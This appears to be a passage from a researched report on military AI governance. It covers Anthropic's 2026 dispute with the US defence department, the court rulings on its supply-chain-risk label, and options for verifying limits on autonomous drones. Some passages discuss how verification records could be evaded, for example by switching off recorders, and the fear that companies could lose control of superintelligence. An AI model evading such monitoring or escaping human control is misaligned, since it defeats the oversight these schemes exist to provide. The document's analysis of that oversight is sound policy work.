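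The limits applied to an existing model that other customers could use to write code or answer letters. They worked like a use ban without inspectors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. The department had given the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

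In autumn 2025 the US defence department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording, "any lawful use", in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

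Hegseth objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company for permission to make an exception. In a crisis, a commander's use of a tool would then have depended on a company executive. Michael also feared that Anthropic might change the model's behaviour. He cited a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

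On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and that week the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

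### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) listed three "red lines", including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and said the agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

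This makes the clause only as strict as the department's own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but doesn't always require a person to control the weapon after its release, so the contract may permit uses that Anthropic's terms would have ruled out. OpenAI said the agreement locked in the law as it then stood. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not do this, citing Supreme Court precedent and a standard work on contract law. If they are right, the department could widen what the contract allows by changing its policy.

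OpenAI relies more on technical controls. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. The company also runs its own safety software, including programs that classify requests, and says this lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had stricter wording but could not monitor compliance. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". Keeping a model off a drone prevents one kind of use, but a model in the cloud could still help prepare the drone's target list.

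### Two designations, two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic might do this. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, and the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

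Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. But Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

Challenges under the second law, from 2018, go to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges there declined to suspend the designation under that law while they considered the case. The department had by then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which published the order. On 25 September the judges upheld the designation two to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the department can therefore keep removing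 Claude and bar its use in defence work.

The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivery, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the department needs new versions and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On this view, Anthropic was a risk because it shapes each new version's behaviour in training, even though the disputed terms restricted only use.

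The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" in this law meant subversive and deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Hegseth's objection to a company veto is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed that. It is a weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat, unless the majority is right that a supplier might build its objections into the next model.

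Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two sides have not announced a settlement.

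### Changing supplier

Anthropic's terms restricted the department for about two years, and replacing Claude was inconvenient enough that officials gave themselves six months to do it. But the terms could last only as long as the department wanted to keep buying from the company. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that there were many other vendors, and the department soon reached an agreement with OpenAI.

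Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures in response to its refusal would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Another company facing similar losses might give way sooner.

The Australia Group's members use a shared list for chemical exports, but AI companies have no equivalent. OpenAI says several leading companies broadly share its red lines, but the companies have no common contract terms, and the department has told its officials to ask all of them for "any lawful use".

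## Which order would suit military AI

Anthropic could not see how the US defence department used Claude, and a foreign government trying to check on American military AI would see even less. For example, a soldier might fly a small armed drone by remote control, watching its video, choosing a target and approving the attack. The manufacturer might also sell optional software that lets the drone find and attack targets without anyone's approval. The drone would look the same from the outside with or without that software.

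### How software differs from chemicals

An army can install one copy of a drone's software on ten thousand drones at almost no cost, whereas making more mustard gas requires more thiodiglycol, a plant and somewhere to store the product. Destroying the software in front of inspectors proves little, because another copy may fit on a memory stick. An update can also change what a weapon does, so a drone that needed a soldier's approval to attack may no longer need it a day later.

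Armies and civilians often use the same AI models. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) points out that an army can take a model built for logistics or surveillance and use it to choose targets. A chemical inspector can ask why a dye factory needs so much thiodiglycol, but an inspector can't tell what software is for from how much of it an office has.

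Physical weapons also give inspectors something to measure. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from the outside, but the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the SS-20 and not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They write that AI has no comparable test, and that research into the inner workings of models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

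The table applies five possible orders to the drone. The breakout times are rough estimates for an army that already flies it by remote control.

| What states restrict first | What the rule forbids | Evidence an inspector would need | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Attacking without a person's approval | Records of who approved each attack | Seconds, if the option is already installed |
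| Design and testing | Fielding the option without required tests, safeguards and records | Test results, and proof that drones in service run the tested software | Minutes to hours, to install another version |
| Transfer | Selling the drone with the option, or supplying the option later | Contracts, shipping papers and update records | None for the maker; one download for a buyer |
| Development | Writing and testing the option | Source code, training data and test flights | Perhaps weeks for a crude version, much longer for a reliable one |
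| All acts at once | All of the above, and keeping the option | All of the above, and proof that no copy survives | As for development, or minutes with a hidden copy |

### Use first

States could agree that a person must approve every attack, which would be a stricter rule than the one in the September 2026 report. The rule would not affect civilian software, and armies could keep the option of attacking without approval installed in case an enemy used it first. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that armies mostly kept to the law of war when their enemies did.

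Retaliation only works as a deterrent if each side can tell when the other has broken the rule. Use is normally the hardest stage of a weapon's life to hide, but AI's role in an attack can be hard to detect. Investigators can often establish that a drone hit a market, which is the evidence they need for a rule against attacking civilians, but the wreckage may not show whether a soldier or the software chose the target. Mustard gas leaves burns that explosives do not, whereas a drone's warhead does the same damage whether a soldier or the software chose the target.

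A dispute over Libya shows the difficulty. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Kallenborn (2025) explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that a person usually controls.

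Even proof that people took part in an attack may be of limited use. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that pointed to out-of-date data in Maven, an AI platform that the Pentagon uses for intelligence. The data still listed the school as a military compound. People were involved in the strike, so a ban on attacks without human approval would probably not have covered it.

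The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that no weapon selects its targets entirely by itself, because people have already narrowed down what it may attack. In *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), Sari suggests defining autonomous weapons by how the operator and the system divide the work. If that is right, an investigator would have to reconstruct what each of them did, and a recording of somebody pressing a button would not be enough.

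Accidents are another problem. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. A software fault in a drone could start a similar exchange, and the army responsible would find it hard to prove that the attack was a mistake.

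### Evidence from the battlefield

Kallenborn thinks investigators should concentrate on checking use after the fact, because making a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. A very fast reaction suggests that software made the decision. So does a swarm of hundreds of drones that adapts to events, since people could hardly control each one. But a large group flying a preprogrammed route can look similar, and few people worry about that kind of autonomy.

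Wreckage can also help show whether a drone attacked on its own. It almost certainly did if it could not receive remote commands, and probably did not if it lacked a chip designed for AI. The drone in the example has both a radio and an AI chip, so its hardware would fit either explanation. Its flight log might show which is correct, but armies can encrypt logs or have the drone destroy itself.

The physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud have proposed that armies keep records for inspectors. The version in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) would work in four steps:

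1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The control station sends its hash to the drone immediately after the attack. The drone stores it with the time, as evidence that the two were in contact.
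4. An international organisation collects the hashes regularly. Months later, when the original records no longer have military value, it asks for some of them and checks that they produce the same hashes.

The organisation could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones. This would be much easier for the army to accept than live monitoring because it would keep its video and tactics secret during the fighting. For drones that blow up when they attack, the control station would store both sets of records.

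A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the software made the hash, but not that the army recorded every attack. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes this problem in civilian software, where every record in a batch can be authentic while others are missing. The paper's own system had this flaw, and its developers had to fix it. The paper also acknowledges that the operator controls the equipment that signs the records. In a war, an army could switch off the recorder and blame enemy jamming.

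Inspectors could compare the records with wreckage and witness accounts, and an army with many unexplained attacks would look guilty. That might expose a policy of autonomous attacks, but not a single autonomous attack.

Some parts of the scheme already exist. Armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and software for making hashes is in common use. Altmann wrote in 2024 that the whole scheme still needed development and testing, first in simulations and then on hardware, and that researchers should study ways to cheat it.

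### Design and testing duties first

It makes sense to introduce some design duties before a use ban, or together with it, because an army can only produce a record of an attack if its equipment was built to record it. States could require every armed drone to log which mode it was in and to show the operator clearly when the autonomous mode was on. They could also require tests for the most serious errors, such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

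Negotiators in Geneva discussed duties of this kind. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS included requests for states to give operators understandable interfaces and to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. In August 2026 the ICRC asked governments to keep passages requiring tests in "realistic and variable" conditions and requiring that these systems be traceable and explainable. The latter requirement could be the basis for a rule on engagement records.

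Such duties suit governments that reject a ban. The American directive on autonomy in weapons already sets design requirements, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls "human control-by-design". But a state could carry out every test, keep perfect records and still field a drone that kills people without anyone's approval. Opponents can reasonably fear that certifying such weapons as well designed would make them respectable.

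Most governments would also be judging their own compliance. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. In others, states report on their own compliance and nobody checks the reports. Design duties would probably start with either no oversight or unchecked self-reporting.

Inspectors could do better if they could examine how a weapon is set up. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) notes the common objection that states would never allow such intrusive inspections, and that even clearly written software can be hard to interpret. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) tries to get around this by opening only part of the weapon to inspection. Inspectors would examine a "verification zone" around the firing system and trace where its commands come from. The rest of the software would stay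 secret, and inspectors would assume that it might contain AI.

The drone would pass inspection if its firing system took commands only from the operator's radio and inspectors could trace those commands to a person. It would fail if the secret part of the software could also give the order to fire, even if the army promised never to use that connection. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check which parts of the drone those chips control.

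The army could still load new software soon after the inspectors left, so Altmann considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. Mittelsteadt suggests keeping a hash of the approved software for comparison on later visits. Another idea is to attach a device that detects changes in the radiation the electronics give off when they run different code. Both methods depend on continued access to the drones, which would be difficult in a war. Mittelsteadt presents them as starting points and says engineers still have to find out whether they are practical.

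### Transfer first

A ban on selling AI weapons could limit their spread without requiring any government to give up its own. According to Altmann, about 40 countries had armed drones in 2024 and about 30 were making or developing them, so some armies depended on foreign suppliers.

Lamberth and Scharre doubt that states can stop AI from spreading, because private companies develop most of it and it is widely available. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have already built paintball guns that fire on their own. A manufacturer could also deliver a drone without this ability and add it through an update after customs checks.

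Export controls could still help, because software alone does not make a useful weapon. The buyer also needs aircraft, warheads and good sensors, which have to cross a border. As with blinding lasers, a brochure advertising attacks without an operator would be useful evidence. Licensing officials could also require sellers to report updates made after delivery.

Such controls are likely to work best against buyers that cannot write their own software. They also have the weakness that the Turkish and Brazilian delegates saw in the gas export ban proposed in 1925, since only the countries that make the drone would keep the option.

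### What a ban on building would cover

States could instead forbid companies to make weapons that can attack on their own, but they would first have to define those weapons. Paragraph 25 of the September report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of" identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without intervention by the person operating it.

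Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated". Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, explains the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon system under the old wording. The new wording might include it, since the two operate together. The chair of the talks told delegates that the meaning had not changed, but Sari is not convinced.

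The problem is greater in a network. A camera at a border post might spot a truck, a computer at headquarters might classify it as a military vehicle, and the drone might then attack it. The next attack might use a different camera and computer. Sari argues that the definition, read literally, could cover every component that can contribute, even one that is not a weapon. States might then have to review ordinary sensors and data systems under Article 36.

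A production ban with this wording would be much harder to apply than a limit on use. A camera maker might not know whether an army would connect its product to an armed drone, and officials would have to decide whether selling a border camera counted as supplying part of an autonomous weapon.

A production ban could also affect many ordinary weapons. Conn and colleagues (2025) describe autonomous functions such as navigation, obstacle avoidance and target identification as ubiquitous in modern weapons. Negotiators who wanted to ban production could restore the phrase "functionally integrated", or prohibit only the software that gives the order to fire without a person's approval. Either option would usually exclude the border camera from the ban.

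### Development first

A ban on development would prevent the manufacturer from writing the option into the drone's software. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover software that targets soldiers, but not a version that targets only empty tanks.

A weapon may be easier to give up before armies rely on it. Lamberth and Scharre make this point about early bans in general, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that the opportunity to prevent autonomous weapons might be gone within a few years. A government that has already trained its troops to rely on such weapons would have to change its war plans as well as delete the software.

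Much of the work looks harmless, however, because rescue services also want drones that can find people, and the same software could track a lost hiker or a soldier. Inspectors would need to find the part that connects tracking to firing, which might be a small piece of code. Test flights with live weapons would be easier to notice, but engineers could do much of the testing in simulations.

Another objection is legal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article, argues that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians can limit where and how armies use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on them. This is a fair criticism of a ban based only on that duty. But the ICRC's concerns about police forces and criminals apply even if the software recognises soldiers accurately.

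### Restricting the most advanced AI

Some researchers want to restrict development for a different reason. They fear that companies will create superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and lose control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would monitor AI chips to prevent this.

The paper opposes waiting and banning harmful uses later. It argues that it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research on a more powerful successor. The reverse is true of gas, where an attack is easier to detect than a secret laboratory. A use ban would also come too late if the first harmful use were an irreversible catastrophe.

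They add that monitoring becomes harder as AI improves. In August 2025, they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough to contribute substantially to creating superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so checking how people use existing models is already more important.

According to the draft, states would probably have to keep inspectors at data centres or switch the chips off until the tools for remote monitoring are ready. Destroying chips would lengthen the breakout time. The draft also discusses gentler checks for sensitive sites, which governments might find easier to accept but other countries could see as unfair.

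Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly conclude that many of the best verification tools are not yet technically feasible, but that inspectors who can enter data centres can often do without them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six layers of verification. It also finds that researchers have paid little attention to how the methods would work together or how states would put them into practice.

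Monitoring chips would also miss advances in AI that come from better data and algorithms rather than more computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how inspectors could enforce a ban on certain kinds of research, such as work on training a model across many scattered computers, which could help a developer avoid inspection. Arms-control treaties have generally not restricted research, and a government that refuses to show its drone software is unlikely to let inspectors into its AI laboratories.

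The case for these proposals is stronger than the case for banning development of the drone's option, as long as advanced models still need large data centres. The drone can recognise a truck with a much smaller model that runs on its own chip, so a country could comply with a treaty on superintelligence and still produce autonomous drones in large numbers. States would need separate rules for superintelligence and autonomous drones, and could negotiate them at the same time.

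### All acts at once

*New Weapons, Proven Precedent* sets out Human Rights Watch's long-standing proposal for a single treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force and bans weapons that operate without it. This treaty could forbid developing, making, selling and using the drone's option together. It would also avoid the complicated limits that tend to break down in war, since "never install this option" is easier to follow than a list of places where soldiers may use it.

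Some exceptions would probably be necessary. Altmann would exempt systems such as the American Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range and has an automatic mode. ICRAC (2018), an international group of academics opposed to autonomous weapons, would allow automatic fire only when people could not react in time, and never against human targets. The group also wants strong compliance measures, because states could easily break this rule and might gain a military advantage.

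A total ban on the option would be nearly impossible to verify while armies kept the drones. Inspectors could confirm that a particular drone did not have the option installed on the day of their visit, but not that nobody had kept a copy. The ban is therefore less like destroying gas stocks than it appears. A state with a hidden copy could break out of the ban in minutes. A victim that had deleted its own software could write a crude version within weeks and install it on drones it already had. Rebuilding a stock of nerve gas would take much longer, but even a few weeks could decide a short war.

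A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. Altmann would prefer such a ban but considers it unrealistic because too many countries already have armed drones. Ukraine and Russia have each built and used more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn.

The main military powers might also stay out of a treaty. Wan and colleagues still recommend negotiating outside the CCW, as states did over cluster munitions. Those talks had a shared goal from the start and a two-year deadline. States could vote instead of needing consensus, and campaign groups took part. Wan and colleagues argue that the resulting treaty damaged the reputation of governments that used the weapons, even though the main military powers didn't join.

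A bad reputation is a weaker deterrent when nobody can prove the offence. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that journalists can photograph, but an army that uses a drone's option to attack without a soldier's approval can say that a soldier approved the attack. A treaty that bans use, development, stockpiling and trade together would therefore still need engagement records or something similar. Wan and colleagues count 17 agreements from the 1990s with independent verification and none from the 2000s, so the treaty's supporters could not assume that governments would accept inspectors.

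Negotiators could agree on every prohibition in one treaty and bring them into force in stages. New drones might need recorders from the first year, while governments had a few years to add them to older ones. The ban on attacks without approval could apply immediately, and the ban on keeping the ability to make such attacks could wait until engineers had shown that inspectors could check for that ability. A date that depended on a successful test would be riskier than the fixed dates in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a government that disliked the ban could delay it by repeatedly finding fault with the test.
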